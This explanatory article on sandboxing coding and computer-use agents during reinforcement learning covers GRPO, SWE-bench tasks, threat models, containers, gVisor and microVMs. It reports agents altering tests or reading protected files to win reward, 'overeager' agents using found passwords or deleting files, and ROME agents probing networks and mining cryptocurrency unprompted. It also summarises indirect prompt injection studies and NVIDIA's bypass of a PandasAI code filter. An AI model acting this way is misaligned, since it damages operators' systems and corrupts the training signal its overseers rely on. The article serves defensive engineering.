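# Isolating and repeating the execution environments of coding and computer-use agents

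## Coding and computer-use environments, and how models are trained in them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. A computer-use agent works through a graphical interface, receiving screenshots and responding with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices made in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

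In this field, an environment consists of a task, the software the agent acts on, and the check that scores the result. Each attempt at the task, called a rollout, takes place in a sandbox, an isolated running instance of that software. Large developers now run millions of sandboxes. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service of the same name, which created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger platform run by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a single unit of which serves about 3 million sandboxes a day on about 160 machines.

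### Actions that leave something behind

Much of the earlier reinforcement learning on language models used problems with a single answer. In mathematics, for example, the model writes an answer, a checker compares it with the known one, and nothing else changes. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a degenerate case of interaction because the model gets no feedback as it works.

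Commands, however, can make lasting changes, called side effects. `pip install` downloads a Python package and writes it to disk, and any program that later imports the package gets the new version. `rm` deletes a file, and a test that opens the file ten steps later fails. Clicking "Send" in a mail program puts a message in someone else's inbox, and the agent can't retrieve it by changing its own machine. A useful agent has to produce side effects, since fixing a bug means changing files.

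Golubev and colleagues formalise the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the decision-maker never sees the full state. The state $z_t$ at step $t$ is all the files, the source code and the running processes. The action $a_t$ is a command, and the observation $o_t$ is only the command's printed output and its exit code (a number that indicates success or failure). The model chooses its next command from the history of commands and outputs, but every action updates the state, whether or not the output shows the change. Two sandboxes can therefore print identical text and still differ, perhaps in a library version or a background program left running, and the difference may only become visible much later.

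### Kernels, containers, images and virtual machines

A process is a running program. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and processes, and a program must go through it to open a file or send data over the network.

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine is a whole computer imitated in software, running a separate operating system with its own kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine built to start quickly and use little memory. Containers are lighter still, but they isolate less strongly because they share the host's kernel. Huang and colleagues use containers for most software-engineering tasks, microVMs for security tasks and computer use, and full virtual machines for Android and for work that needs a complete commercial operating system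 or heavy graphics. Sandman runs its agents' code in containers.

A sandbox starts from an image, which is a stored filesystem. For a coding task, the image holds the operating system's files, the programming language, the libraries and the project's code. DSec builds this filesystem from separate layers: a base image with the operating-system dependencies, a workspace with the task's repository, and toolkits that change often. Each sandbox writes to its own layer on top, so the layers below stay unchanged for the next sandbox.

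An image fixes only files, so the clock, the available processor time and the replies of outside servers can still differ between runs. The network matters most, because a command such as `pip install` normally fetches whatever a remote server offers at that moment. Operators can restrict this traffic. For example, a sample request in DSec's documentation allows a sandbox to reach PyPI, the public index of Python packages, but blocks npm, the JavaScript equivalent.

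### One repair task from start to finish

The usual format for repair tasks comes from *SWE-bench* (2023) by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The developers' own fix, called the reference patch, edits about 33 lines on average. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys successors to SWE-bench, including versions for Java and versions whose issues include images.

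Suppose an issue reports that a date parser crashes on 29 February. The training system starts a sandbox from the task's image, with the repository at its base commit, the recorded version from before the fix. The model receives the text of the issue and writes a command, such as a search for the parser's name. A program outside the sandbox passes the command in and returns the output to the model, which then writes another command. In later turns the model might open the file, reproduce the crash, edit a line and run the project's tests.

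Developers give their agents different tools. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, gives the agent a single tool that runs any shell command, and its rollouts take tens to hundreds of tool calls. The agent in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) has five tools, for viewing files, editing them, running shell commands, running tests and submitting. Its shell commands time out after 60 seconds by default, and each rollout ends after at most 50 turns.

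Environments also differ in what carries over from one command to the next. The small agent program mini-swe-agent runs every command as an independent process, according to its PyPI page, so file edits persist but a change of working directory does not. Sandman keeps one shell process alive, so the working directory, shell settings and background programs all carry over. An agent trained under one arrangement may well make mistakes under the other.

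When the model stops, its work has to be extracted. In EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic*, a benchmark built on the mini-swe-agent loop, the model prints its own patch, a text listing of the lines to remove and add. Amazon's training program instead generates the patch by comparing the repository with the base commit. It then applies the patch in a second sandbox, started from the same image, and runs the tests there. Only the changes in the patch carry over, so installed packages, damaged system files and leftover servers in the first sandbox cannot affect the test results.

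The system in *Rufus-Air* instead uploads the tests into the sandbox where the model has been working and runs them against the final state. This suits terminal tasks, where the correct result may be an installed program or a running service that a patch would not capture. The drawback is that every side effect of the rollout is still present when the tests run.

The tests come in two groups, as defined in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests must pass both before and after, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. SWE-bench has a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. A parser turns the test log into individual results, and the rollout receives a reward of 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise. Golubev and colleagues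 also subtract a penalty once a rollout exceeds a set number of steps.

### How the reward changes the model

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the task may have been easy. The training procedure needs a baseline for comparison. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets it from a second model, typically of comparable size, that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model. The model under training attempts the same task several times, and the group's average serves as the baseline. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

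$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

If two of eight rollouts of the date-parser task pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update makes the tokens (word fragments) that the model wrote in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing rollouts less likely. The training method limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities. If all eight rollouts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Golubev and colleagues drop such groups.

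*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the spread favours questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For example, if only one rollout in eight passes, its advantage rises to +2.65. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern for agents and considers a fixed divisor of 1 as an alternative.

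Groups are also expensive to sample when each rollout needs its own computer. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per mathematics question, while for software tasks Golubev and colleagues used 10 rollouts and Yan and colleagues used 8. *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026) lists the need for many samples among the main weaknesses of group-based methods, though it also describes these methods as widely adopted.

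Even this crude signal can improve a model. Golubev and colleagues started from an open model with 72 billion parameters that solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of the benchmark. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts raised its score to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. The final model solved 35% and 32% of the tasks in two sets held out from training.

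A remaining weakness is that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the model deletes a file by mistake, restores it and then fixes the bug, the update rewards the deletion along with the fix. Feng and colleagues address this by finding states that several rollouts passed through and comparing what the model did next from each. Their method beat GRPO by more than 12% on simulated household chores and more than 9% on simulated online shopping. Matching states is harder in a software sandbox because most of the state never appears in the output.

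### What the group comparison requires

The rollouts in a group should differ only in what the model chose to do, because their mean reward is not a sensible baseline unless they all started the same task from the same state. Feng and colleagues define a group as rollouts that share one task and one initial state, $s_1^{(1)} = s_1^{(2)} = \dots = s_1^{(N)}$. *TAPO* (2026), which also concerns training agents, states the same condition.

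Suppose the model has mastered the date-parser task and would pass all eight times, but two rollouts fail because their sandboxes start without a library that the tests need. All the advantages should have been zero, but the six passing rollouts get +0.58 and the two failing ones get −1.73, so the update pushes the model away from correct commands. The formula has no term for the state of the sandbox, so it attributes the whole difference to the model. Wrong test results cause the same kind of error. Random faults mostly add noise, which more data can average out. Faults that are more common in long rollouts than in short ones are worse, because they teach the model to stop early.

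Rollouts need to be isolated from one another as well as started from identical states. If two sandboxes write to the same database, or compete for the same processor until a test times out, the reward for each rollout depends on the other rollout as well as on the model.

This kind of training therefore places three requirements on the systems that run the environments. The first is isolation, which means that an agent's actions stay inside its sandbox except for contacts the operator has allowed. Huang and colleagues require it because agents may corrupt filesystems, exhaust resources or interfere with system components, and so disrupt other work on the same machine.

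Repeatability means that every rollout of a task starts from the same state and that the same final code gets the same verdict. The image helps ensure this, as does the choice of tasks. Golubev and colleagues ran their candidate tasks' tests 50 times and removed the tasks whose results varied, mostly because of calls to external services or floating-point inaccuracies.

Safe parallel running means that sandboxes stay isolated and repeatable when many run at once. A single job on DSec may request up to 32,000 sandboxes within a short window, because a training batch cannot use a sandbox until its environment is ready.

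## Why a model's actions are treated as untrusted

Isolation takes time and memory, and it matters mainly because operators can't assume every command is safe. An action is untrusted if the system around it must withstand it even when it is mistaken, exploitative or hostile. The term describes how engineers design the system, not what the model intends. For example, an `rm` command that is trusted when a developer types it on her own laptop is untrusted when a sandbox service runs it for a model.

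Both large platforms described above explicitly separate trusted components from untrusted ones. Yan and colleagues trust the training program, the graders (the programs that score the results) and the software that controls the cluster. They do not trust code from Amazon's own models or other workloads on the same cluster. Huang and colleagues keep the trusted servers that run DeepSeek's training code on a separate network from the sandboxes and allow traffic between them only through one gateway.

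### Error, reward-seeking and hostile input

Harmful actions have three main sources. One is ordinary error: the model misjudges what a command will do or how far its permission extends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes honest mistakes from "overeager" behaviour. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's list, an honest mistake might be assuming that a shared resource exists only for testing. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not approve, for example by using a password it happened to find or deleting a file that seemed to be in the way. Overeager actions are hard to detect because they look like reasonable problem-solving. OpenAI (2025) likewise covers data-destructive actions and cyber safety in separate sections of the safety report for one of its Codex coding models.

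Agents also pursue reward in ways their designers did not intend. In a coding task, for example, a model can sometimes pass by finding a leftover answer or altering the tests. Designers cannot always tell this apart from a mistake. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The logs contained attempts to use `chattr`, a Linux command that can lock a file so that even the administrator must remove the lock before changing it. An agent might do this to protect its own work, to sabotage the tests or by mistake. The system has to withstand the command in every case, so its designers do not need to determine the reason.

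Hostile input is text or code that someone else wrote to make the agent do harm. A language model receives its instructions and the files it reads as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a file as if it were an instruction. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks on agents that work in a terminal, lists documents, web pages, code comments and screenshots among the possible hiding places. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the user's conversation with the agent. It also describes a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that let text in a project's documentation or metadata make it run arbitrary shell commands during routine work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card*, the possible results include leaking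 the user's code, inserting a backdoor and deleting every file on a computer.

Estimates of how often these attacks work vary widely. The survey cites tests of production coding agents in which 50–80% of attacks succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competition counted an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it, which lowers these rates, but letting attackers see the whole conversation raises them.

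Training is also exposed to hostile input, because the tasks contain code and documentation from public repositories. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's ROME model, describes planting malicious files and vulnerable dependencies in some tasks so that the model would learn to avoid them.

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a file can redirect a model during training without giving it instructions. In one scenario, the text says that another team's new model, stored at a given path, would make a developer's achievements worthless. The researchers trained two small reasoning models on ordinary coding problems and counted a scenario as harmful if the model produced damaging code at least once during training. When the background text was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task), 3.3% of scenarios were harmful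 for the smaller model and 5.8% for the larger. When it was in a file next to the coding problem, the rates were 84.2% and 69.2%. The scenarios were built to provoke harm and the threshold for counting it was low, but the comparison suggests that agents give a lot of weight to what they find in their environment.

### The argument for assuming the worst

Every action a model takes is treated as untrusted because nobody reviews it before it runs, training leads the model to try unusual actions, large numbers of rollouts make rare events common, and some damage is permanent.

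People can't review every action at this scale. Suppose each of DSec's 3 million daily sandboxes runs 20 commands, and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each. Reviewing them all would take about 167,000 hours, a full working day for more than 20,000 people. Ordinary users are giving up review too. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default in most plans of its coding agent from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead.

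Automatic review can also fail. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their flaws, bypassed a filter in the PandasAI library. PandasAI turned users' questions into Python code and checked the code for dangerous operations before running it. The team called functions in unapproved libraries that the approved ones had imported, which let it run any command on the machine. NVIDIA recommends filters as an additional defence but regards a sandbox as the only reliable boundary. *What Broke & Why* also recommends a command filter, on top of a sandbox with no network access.

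Reinforcement learning depends on unusual actions, because a group of identical rollouts would leave nothing to compare. The model therefore samples its commands with some randomness, and some of them have nothing to do with the task. *Let It Flow* reports that during ROME's training, agents probed internal networks and mined cryptocurrency although no prompt had asked for it.

Whether such an action becomes more frequent depends on the reward. If a harmful shortcut produces the only pass in a group, the update makes it more likely. Training can also suppress harm. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct a model to leak data while it solved coding problems. The share of harmful outputs fell quickly, because those outputs usually failed to solve the problem, but it settled above zero. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, the share rose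 during training.

The effect of scale is simple arithmetic. Suppose a harmful event has a probability of $p = 10^{-6}$ in each sandbox. Across DSec's $n = 3{,}000{,}000$ sandboxes a day, the expected number of events is

$$np = 3{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 3$$

and, if the events are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95.$$

The operator should therefore expect about 21 such events a week, but a trial of 10,000 rollouts before launch would have a 99% chance of containing none.

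Actual rates of destructive actions may be higher. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures from an internal simulation: 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. If those rates applied to each sandbox on DSec, there would be 90 and 570 destructive actions a day, respectively. These counts are only illustrative, since DSec runs other models on other tasks.

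An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast rare behaviours at up to 1,000 times the scale they had tested. A one-in-a-million event may therefore come from a single task in 100,000 that triggers it one time in ten. The events would then cluster whenever that task came up, so the assumption that they are independent would be wrong.

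The last premise is that some damage outlasts the sandbox. Deleting a sandbox undoes every change to its own files, but not side effects elsewhere, such as a sent email. OpenAI's *Operator system card*, which covers a computer-use agent, warns of mistakes that are hard to reverse and describes confirmation prompts before critical actions. A training run with thousands of simultaneous rollouts has nobody to answer such prompts. Repeating a command can also do harm. Yan and colleagues send each command only once because one that timed out may already have partly run.

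### Three accidents without bad intent

A developer might object that this reasoning fits strangers' code better than its own model's, since the developer trained the model, chose the tasks and can cut off the network. Some projects seem to act on this view. Zhang and colleagues found several open-source repositories that use no sandbox when training models on code. The researchers also concede that the harms they studied need particular conditions and probably occur only sporadically in current practice.

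The best evidence for treating a model's actions as untrusted comes from three accidents on DSec, which Huang and colleagues attribute to ordinary commands and mistakes in execution. In one, an agent used `grep`, the standard Linux tool for finding text in files, to search everything from the root directory down. The search entered `/proc`, a directory whose "files" expose information about the running kernel. Reading one of them, `/proc/kpagecgroup`, triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

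The second accident happened in a security task that required the agent to exploit a vulnerability on a separate virtual machine. Instead of forwarding its attack commands to that machine, the agent ran them in its own container and crashed the kernel the container was running on.

In the third, an agent ran `yes`, a program that prints the same line until something stops it. DSec records the output of commands so users can collect it later, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes.

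Being certain of the model's intentions would not have prevented any of these accidents. A filter would probably have missed two of them, because `grep` and `yes` are usually harmless. Huang and colleagues state that DSec's file and network controls give no general defence against actions that trigger kernel bugs.

The objection is more persuasive about how strong the isolation should be. A model that makes mistakes will occasionally trigger a kernel bug by accident, but an attacker will look for one. Yan and colleagues run model-written code with administrator rights in containers that share the machine's kernel, and explicitly do not claim to protect against a malicious neighbour. That is a reasonable compromise if error is the main risk. It becomes harder to defend as models get better at finding security flaws, or if their tasks contain hostile code.

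### What the damage reaches

Zhang and colleagues sort harmful code by method into ten kinds, which affect files, system resources or the network. Sorting by what the action damages is more useful for designing a sandbox, because the same method can damage different things. A program that fills a disk harms only its own rollout if its sandbox has a storage limit, but it can stop every sandbox on the machine if the sandboxes share the space.

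| What is damaged | Example | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| The host | A file search crashes the kernel | Restarting the machine and repeating the rollouts that were on it |
| Other rollouts | One program uses so much processor time that a neighbour's tests time out | Finding the affected rollouts and discarding their rewards |
| The reward | An agent adds a file that makes the tests pass | Removing the false result before the model learns from it |
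| The outside world | An agent sends private code to an unknown server | Often impossible |

An agent's actions can damage things unrelated to its goal, including infrastructure. On DSec, an agent that was trying to gain reward by reading protected files for answers corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down.

Damage to the reward is easier to miss than damage to the host. A damaged host usually stops responding, while a rollout with a corrupted reward finishes normally and produces an ordinary-looking number. Yan and colleagues found that earlier versions of their service let an unrelated container on the cluster run commands inside their sandboxes without a password. In a grading sandbox, that container could have changed the files and therefore the reward. They have since added authentication. They observed no one exploiting the gap, but they did not audit past use.

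## What separates a sandbox from its host: processes, containers and virtual machines

How far the damage from a crash or a deleted file spreads depends on what a sandbox shares with its host, the machine it runs on. When an agent's `grep` crashed a kernel on DSec, everything else using that kernel stopped too.

A program requests a service from the kernel by making a system call, which hands the processor to the kernel until the request has been handled. To open a file, the program passes the kernel a path such as `/repo/parser.py`. The kernel finds the file, checks the program's permissions and returns a number that the program uses for later reads and writes. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a serious bug in the kernel code for one of them can give a program control of the whole machine. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

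Ordinary processes have separate memory but share a directory tree, so two rollouts running as ordinary processes would edit the same `/repo/parser.py`.

### Private directories

The lightest solution gives each rollout its own directory tree and little else. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two Linux features. A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own list of which storage appears at which path. `chroot` then makes a chosen directory the root, so every path that begins with `/` starts there. The directory holds a copy of the project and a Python virtual environment, which is a folder with the packages the project needs.

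When the agent's program opens `/repo/parser.py`, the host's kernel starts the lookup in the private directory and finds this rollout's copy. The program has no path to files elsewhere on the machine, except for some system directories and the main Python installation. These appear in each sandbox through bind mounts, which make an existing directory available at a second path without copying it. If a sandbox can write to one of these directories, its changes affect every other sandbox, so the operator needs to make the mounts read-only.

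The method saves space because a virtual environment takes about 100 MB, while a container image usually takes gigabytes. Yuan and colleagues needed 89 GB for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 605 GB for container images. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters, preparing a sandbox took 24 seconds on average, compared with 89 seconds for a container. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 3.4 percentage points either way, from 5.8% to 9.2% with private directories and from 5.2% to 8.6% with containers.

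The speed advantage over containers shrinks as more sandboxes run on one machine. With 64 sandboxes, preparation took 11 seconds, compared with 67 for containers. With 256, it took 116 seconds, compared with 124, and complete rollouts took longer than in containers, at 551 seconds against 431. Each sandbox has to unpack its files from an archive, and the disk and processors could not keep up. Spreading the 256 sandboxes over two machines cut preparation to 21 seconds.

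Yuan and colleagues describe their boundary as lighter than a container's and less suitable for untrusted or potentially malicious code. That is a serious limitation for operators who treat everything a model writes as untrusted. The authors suggest using containers for tasks with strict system-level requirements and private directories for the rest, which are mostly Python projects.

*Sandlock* (2026) also confines individual processes, but with stricter controls on what they can do. It argues that containers and microVMs require too much setup for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Sandlock is designed to start a sandbox in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights, and to let the user preview a command's file changes before keeping or discarding them.

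### What a Docker container adds

Docker is the best-known software for running containers. It combines several kernel features, each of which restricts something different.

Namespaces restrict what a process can see. A container has its own files, list of processes and network stack, the software that sends and receives network traffic. An agent that lists the running programs therefore sees only those in its container and can't stop those in other containers. However, some things have no namespace. According to Docker's documentation, these include the date and time and the kernel's keyring, which stores cryptographic keys.

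Control groups, or cgroups, measure how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a process uses, and can cap each of them. According to Docker, they can stop a container from using up the machine's resources, but they do not keep it out of another container's data. The operator has to choose suitable caps. The sample request in DSec's documentation, for example, is for four processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

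Capabilities divide the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate permissions. Docker gives a container only some of them, so root inside a container can install packages, for example, but can't load new code into the kernel. An operator can also withhold the permission to make a file unchangeable, which would block the `chattr` commands in the training logs described earlier.

Seccomp filters system calls. Docker's default filter lists the calls that a container may make and blocks about 44 others. The blocked calls include those that set the clock or use the keyring, which partly makes up for the missing namespaces. The list needs maintenance. For example, Docker now blocks one type of socket because of a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface that received its public identifier in 2026. A filter also can't block calls that nearly every program needs, such as those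 for opening and reading files, which is all that the `grep` that crashed DSec's kernel was doing.

With user namespaces enabled, root inside the container corresponds to an ordinary user on the host, so a program that escapes the container has only that user's rights. Docker has supported user namespaces since version 1.10 but leaves them off by default.

Suppose the agent's program now opens `/repo/parser.py` in a Docker container. The seccomp filter allows the call, and the host's kernel looks up the path in the container's mount namespace. There it finds a stack of layers, with the container's writable layer on top of the read-only layers of the image. The kernel uses the topmost copy of the file. Before the program can change a file that exists only in the image, the kernel copies it into the writable layer. All of this happens in the host's kernel, which also serves every other container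 on the machine.

In Docker's default configuration, every permitted system call runs code in the shared kernel, and root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host. Docker warns that the default capabilities and mounts may not fully isolate a container, especially in combination with a kernel flaw. Docker's background program normally runs as root, and anyone who controls it can give a container access to the host's entire filesystem. A training system that starts containers through this program must therefore deny the agent access to it.

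Other container systems may not apply Docker's defaults. Sandman starts its containers through Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster of machines. Yan and colleagues set no seccomp filter, and their cluster does not supply one by default.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor, an open-source sandbox developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This second kernel, called the Sentry, runs in user space, meaning that the host treats it as an ordinary program. Its developers rewrote much of Linux for it, including the filesystems, memory management and networking. They used Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, the largest class of security flaws in kernels.

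When the agent's program tries to open `/repo/parser.py`, gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, which looks up the path in its own filesystem. The Sentry has very limited access to the host, so a helper process called the Gofer provides the container's files. The Gofer opens the file through the host's kernel, and the Sentry returns a file descriptor to the program. The host's kernel still reads the disk, but the request comes from gVisor rather than the agent's program. The Sentry handles some other calls without the host, such as when a program requests its own process ID, which the Sentry looks up in its own table.

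According to the gVisor documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel to break out, and the two share no code. gVisor would probably also have prevented the `grep` crash, because the Sentry generates its own version of `/proc`. gVisor's *Security Model* says that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture." gVisor does not prevent attacks that exploit the processor's design or protect anything the sandbox has permission to reach.

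Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under the Sentry, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes in its comparison of ways to isolate agents. Programs in the sandbox also can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. *Sandlock* mentions build tools, which often depend on fine details of system calls, as a particular compatibility problem.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a large training run. The company Reflection trained its open model Beam on more than 100 million rollouts, at first isolating its sandboxes only with gVisor. As Reflection added more complex tasks, including some that run several containers together, a growing number of tasks, some from important external benchmarks, hit missing features and subtle bugs. Reflection moved the affected tasks to Kata Containers, which runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine,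 and reports that this matches real Linux more closely.

Subtle bugs are a bigger problem in training than outright failures. An operator can see when a program won't start, but if one test fails because the Sentry handles a rare case differently from Linux, the rollout gets a reward of 0 and the update penalises a correct repair.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor's hardware confines the guest to its own memory, and a host program called a virtual machine monitor supplies virtual devices such as a disk and a network card.

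When the agent's program opens `/repo/parser.py` in a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles the call. It looks up the path, finds which blocks of the virtual disk hold the data and requests them. The monitor fetches the blocks through the host's kernel and delivers them to the guest. The host's kernel therefore handles the monitor's reads and never the agent's own system calls. If the agent crashes the guest kernel, it loses its own sandbox, but the other sandboxes keep running.

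MicroVMs are a minimal version of this arrangement. Firecracker, the monitor DSec uses for its microVMs, emulates only a few devices and starts a machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). Having fewer devices also improves security, because a hostile guest could attack the code behind each one. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon's Lambda and Fargate cloud services use Firecracker, as do the commercial agent sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox.

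Kata Containers offers similar isolation and works with container tools. The user supplies an ordinary container image, and Kata runs it in a small virtual machine. On Kubernetes, an operator can select gVisor or Kata through the RuntimeClass setting, which helps explain why Reflection could treat Kata as a near drop-in replacement.

MicroVMs need hardware support for virtualization. Many rented cloud machines are already virtual machines, so the operator must either rent a physical machine instead or run the microVM inside the rented virtual machine (nested virtualization).

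Virtual machines also use more memory. The guest kernel keeps a copy of file data it has read, and the host's kernel may keep another. Memory the guest has freed also stays reserved unless the guest reports it to the host. Huang and colleagues let the guests on one host read files directly from a single copy in the host's memory, which cut peak memory use by 40%. Reporting freed memory and clearing out file data the guest no longer used together cut total use over time by 21% but barely changed the peak.

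Compatibility is good but not perfect. For example, Docker's usual storage system can't run on top of the layered filesystem that DSec's microVMs use, so tasks that start their own Docker containers need an additional virtual disk.

Researchers disagree on how gVisor compares with a virtual machine. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below Kata's because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks the two in the same order. Both rankings are background for other proposals and are not based on attacks on the two systems.

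gVisor's developers consider their design similar to a virtual machine, since the program gets a kernel to itself in both cases. They also describe virtual machines as the gold standard of isolation. Virtual machines have the simpler argument, because the hardware enforces the boundary and the guest has few ways to reach the host. Even so, the answer depends on the expected attack. *SideKernel* makes this point about policy-based sandboxes on macOS, where it leaves the comparison with microVMs to a separate study.

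### Full virtual machines

A full virtual machine opens a file the same way a microVM does, but its guest kernel doesn't have to be Linux. It also emulates many more devices, including graphics hardware. DSec uses the emulator QEMU to run Android in a full virtual machine.

The additional devices make the machine more complete but not necessarily safer, since they give a hostile guest more code to attack. Huang and colleagues give microVMs and full virtual machines the same top mark for isolation. Full virtual machines use the most resources of any option on DSec, so they make sense mainly for tasks that won't run on anything smaller.

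### Startup, memory and density compared

| Boundary | Kernel that opens the file | Startup | Density or memory | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private directory | Host's | 11–24 s under moderate load, including unpacking | About 100 MB of disk for each environment | Mostly Python projects on Linux |
| Container | Host's | 1.5–2.5 s on Kubernetes | Up to 3,200 on a DSec machine | Most Linux software |
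| gVisor | The Sentry, with files supplied by the Gofer | No guest machine to boot | Takes and releases memory as needed | Some Linux software fails or behaves differently |
| MicroVM | Guest's | Low hundreds of milliseconds to boot | Up to 800 on a DSec machine | Nearly all Linux software |
| Full virtual machine | Guest's | Usually the slowest | Highest overhead | Other operating systems and graphics |

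The startup times come from different tests, so they can't be ranked directly. A container should start faster than a virtual machine because it has no kernel to boot. Huang and colleagues report this for DSec, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface* reports it for Kata compared with Docker. But Yan and colleagues measured medians of 1.45 to 2.46 seconds for three systems that create containers through Kubernetes, and 0.08 seconds for CubeSandbox, which restores microVMs from a saved state. The microVMs had a quarter of the containers' processor allowance and half their memory. Most of the difference probably comes from the work Kubernetes does to place and connect each container, and from CubeSandbox not having to boot its microVMs.

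Downloading the image can take longer than either. In other tests with Sandman, creating a container took 4.1 seconds when the image was already on the machine and 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download it. An operator who wants faster startup may therefore gain more from improving how images are handled than from weakening the boundary.

Containers have a clearer advantage in density, the number of sandboxes on one machine. DSec has run stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a machine. Each machine has roughly 1.5 TB of memory, so those counts allow about 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. Huang and colleagues describe both counts as operating points they have reached, not hard limits, so the fourfold gap is not a fixed ratio. On one machine they followed for a day, the counts peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs.

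The number of sandboxes that fit on a machine can depend more on the operator's memory policy than on the type of boundary. DSec lets its sandboxes request more resources in total than the machine has, because most of them use far less than they request. About 90% use no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity on average. Sandman reserves everything a sandbox requests, usually 8 GB of memory, so only 21 of its containers fit on one of its smaller machines. As a result, Sandman fits far fewer sandboxes on a machine than DSec does with microVMs, even though containers are lighter.

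DSec lets users choose among four types of sandbox, which it calls backends. Three are the containers, microVMs and full virtual machines described above. The fourth, FnCall, runs short programs that need no lasting state, such as solutions to programming puzzles. It sends each program to a container that is already running and cleans up afterwards as well as it can. This avoids almost all of the startup time, but FnCall offers the weakest isolation of the four because anything the cleanup misses remains for the next program.

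### Whether containers are enough for training

Yan and colleagues chose containers for Sandman and are unusually open about the risks. A microVM for each sandbox would have required physical machines or nested virtualization. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outgoing traffic, and the authors have not measured how much gVisor would slow their tasks. Their own table sets out what each boundary protects. In simplified form:

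| Boundary | What it protects | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The agent's code runs in a container without special privileges | The kernel is shared, the code runs as root, and there is no seccomp filter, user namespace or read-only root filesystem |
| Outgoing traffic | Rules block all traffic except internal traffic and replies | Sandboxes without these rules |
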